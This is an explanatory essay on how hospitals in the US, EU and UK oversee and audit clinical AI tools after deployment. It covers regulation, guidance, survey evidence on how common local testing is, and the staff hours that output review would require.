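In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance, test tools locally, monitor them more closely where the risk to patients is higher, and share safety events confidentially. Hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation. The American Medical Association published a toolkit the same year that includes oversight and monitoring among its steps for health systems. Both documents let hospitals decide the size of any sample.

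US regulators have been more specific elsewhere, as in the 10% rule for negative cervical smears. It would be easy to check compliance with a similar rule for AI, but a fixed percentage protects small sites least, so regulators could instead set the error rate that a review must be able to detect. Some small clinics would have to pool their results to meet this requirement.

### The European Union

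European medical device law requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their products after sale. The AI Act, a separate law, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment.

Manufacturers will have to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically requires the design to help these people stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs they notice, which a hospital could do by planting errors among the outputs.

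Article 26 of the Act covers hospitals. As Cognizant summarises it, a hospital must use the system according to the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system's operation, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities. The article doesn't set a sample size for review, but the manufacturer's instructions could. If they told hospitals to check 50 cases a month, a hospital that did not would probably be in breach.

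The instructions would therefore limit use more firmly in Europe than the intended use does in the United States. A hospital can also take on the duties of a manufacturer if it gives a high-risk purpose, such as diagnosis, to a general chatbot that was not sold as a high-risk product.

Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as triaging emergency patients, the date is now 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed revising device law to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, so the 2028 duties could still change.

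### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, stronger rules on how manufacturers monitor medical devices in use have applied since 16 June 2025. (The Royal College of Radiologists gives the date as 1 October 2024, which is when separate rules on medical radiation changed.) Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, report serious incidents and analyse what they learn from the device's use. Northern Ireland follows European device law.

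The Royal College of Radiologists refers to two clinical safety standards for NHS software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the product. DCB0160 requires a hospital to name a clinician as its safety officer, keep a log of hazards and, before the system goes live, make a written case that it is safe. The hospital must update these records when the system changes. For software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, the radiation rules also legally require hospitals to keep an inventory of products and versions.

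NHS England applies the standard to AI scribes as well as scans, and its 2025 guidance treats scribes that summarise consultations as likely to be medical devices. Similar products generally reach American hospitals without FDA clearance.

Neither standard specifies how many outputs a hospital should audit. The College wants departments to set the frequency, sample size and thresholds for action in existing meetings where staff discuss errors. It accepts lighter monitoring of low-risk tools, so that checking doesn't use up the time the AI saves. It also asks each department to name one person to be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

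It makes sense for departments to decide how much to check, because a tool that flags pneumothorax needs closer checking than one that measures bone age. But the College sets no minimum, so a department that checked ten scans a year could claim to follow the advice. The College could leave that decision to departments and still ask them to publish the smallest rise in errors that their audits would probably detect.

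### Who has the information to find a fault

Suppose an update makes an AI tool for detecting pneumothorax miss small ones. The manufacturer knows about the update and receives complaints from across its customers, but it usually doesn't see the patients' final diagnoses. Each hospital has the diagnoses but may not know about the update or about similar misses elsewhere, and the doctor on duty sees only one patient. Each has a duty to act on what they know, but nobody can easily see the whole pattern.

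The College recommends that hospitals and suppliers share data. It gives departments a list of questions for suppliers, including whether they will provide the surveillance plan, report failure rates, retest the product after updates and tell customers about incidents at other sites. Many hospitals buy a platform that runs several companies' models, and the College advises them to settle in advance whether the platform company or the model's manufacturer will produce the monitoring data.

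A hospital has the most power to get these answers before it signs a contract. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of every new version and provide an exportable record of each output, including the score and version that produced it. Without that record, the hospital can't draw a random sample of outputs. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart tests, proposes that hospitals keep their own record of the installed version and remain responsible for authorising and overseeing the tool, whatever the supplier provides. It is reasonable to give hospitals these responsibilities because only they can decide which of their patients the tool will see.

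Clinicians are usually professionally responsible for the final decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that physicians are accountable for how they use AI. A 2026 paper in BMJ Future Health notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. It criticises this reliance on clinicians, arguing that they already work at the limits of their time and attention.

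The evidence on sign-off supports the criticism. Making a doctor responsible for an error doesn't help the doctor notice it. It can make matters worse if a hospital treats the signature as proof that someone has checked the output, and so doesn't pay for an audit. It would be fairer to hold clinicians responsible for errors that a careful colleague would have noticed in the time available, and the hospital for finding out how often that happens.

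### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA include a surveillance plan, citing a review of public FDA documents on 692 devices authorised up to 2023. The review used a narrower measure, finding that the documents for 62 devices (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer could have had a plan without it appearing in the FDA's summary, and a plan may rely on complaints or audits instead of a prospective study. The share of products with some form of monitoring is therefore probably higher than 9%.

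The same review found that about 63% of the documents gave no sample size for the manufacturer's tests, and only about a fifth gave the age of the patients. So a hospital that wants to know whether a tool suits its older patients will often have to ask the company.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a 2026 review of 12 clinical AI studies, which found that nearly all the projects involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This doesn't support Yesil's further claim that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, because researchers often finish a paper before long-term monitoring begins, or leave it out. The finding does suggest that researchers pay little attention to the subject. Another review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024),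 similarly describes the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and varied.

Nong and colleagues' 2025 analysis of a 2023 survey found that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a later systematic review, reports that 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and 51.4% had no process for assessing bias. Both sources suggest that a large minority of hospitals had not tested accuracy.

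These surveys probably make practice look better than it is. A hospital that tested one model once, before launch, can answer yes to a question about accuracy. That answer doesn't show whether anyone has reviewed the model's outputs since, how many they reviewed, or whether they included patients the model didn't flag. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant figure, the number of hospitals nationwide that regularly review a random sample of AI outputs.

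Limits on use are also hard to measure from outside. Wolters Kluwer published a survey of 355 American doctors and nurses about generative AI, which the research firm Ipsos conducted in March 2026. TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption* reports that 48% used it every day at work, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy. About half of those who knew of a policy, or about 14% of everyone surveyed, said it listed approved and unapproved tools. Some of the others may work in hospitals that do have a list, but a limit that staff have never heard of won't change what they do, so their awareness is a useful measure here.

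### Staff, money and access to data

For another report, researchers interviewed 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 92% of the organisations that had installed outside AI products had evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted the staff's workflow, while others meant tracking its accuracy, bias and safety over time. Eleven of the 27 said a shortage of money, time or skilled staff held back their AI plans. The sample is small, and large organisations with an interest in AI may have been more willing to take part.

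Smaller hospitals probably find this harder. In the analysis by Nong and colleagues, hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test models on their own data. The hospitals that test least may therefore also have the fewest specialists to notice a mistake.

Even large health systems struggle with the number of AI products they use. Inova, in Virginia, uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It used to track them in spreadsheets and Word documents. Suppliers provided performance reports, but each covered a single product, so results were hard to compare across the organisation.

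If Inova reviewed 100 outputs a week from each of its 70 features, at three minutes each, it would need 350 hours a week, or about nine full-time clinicians. After a year of adding 12 features a month, it would need about 27. Many of the features probably have little to do with patient care, and some outputs take longer than three minutes to judge, but no hospital is likely to employ that many people to review outputs.

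Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 uses for AI, and a dedicated team tests the riskier ones before launch and monitors them afterwards. The hospital is now testing whether the commercial software that Inova bought can reduce this work. Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, says the software can't yet automate the whole process but can shorten it. If a hospital like Inova limited its weekly samples to the ten tools most likely to harm patients, the reviews would take about 50 hours a week, which a large health system could probably staff. The hospital would still need quicker checks on the other 60 tools, such as tracking how often each one runs and how its share of positive outputs changes.
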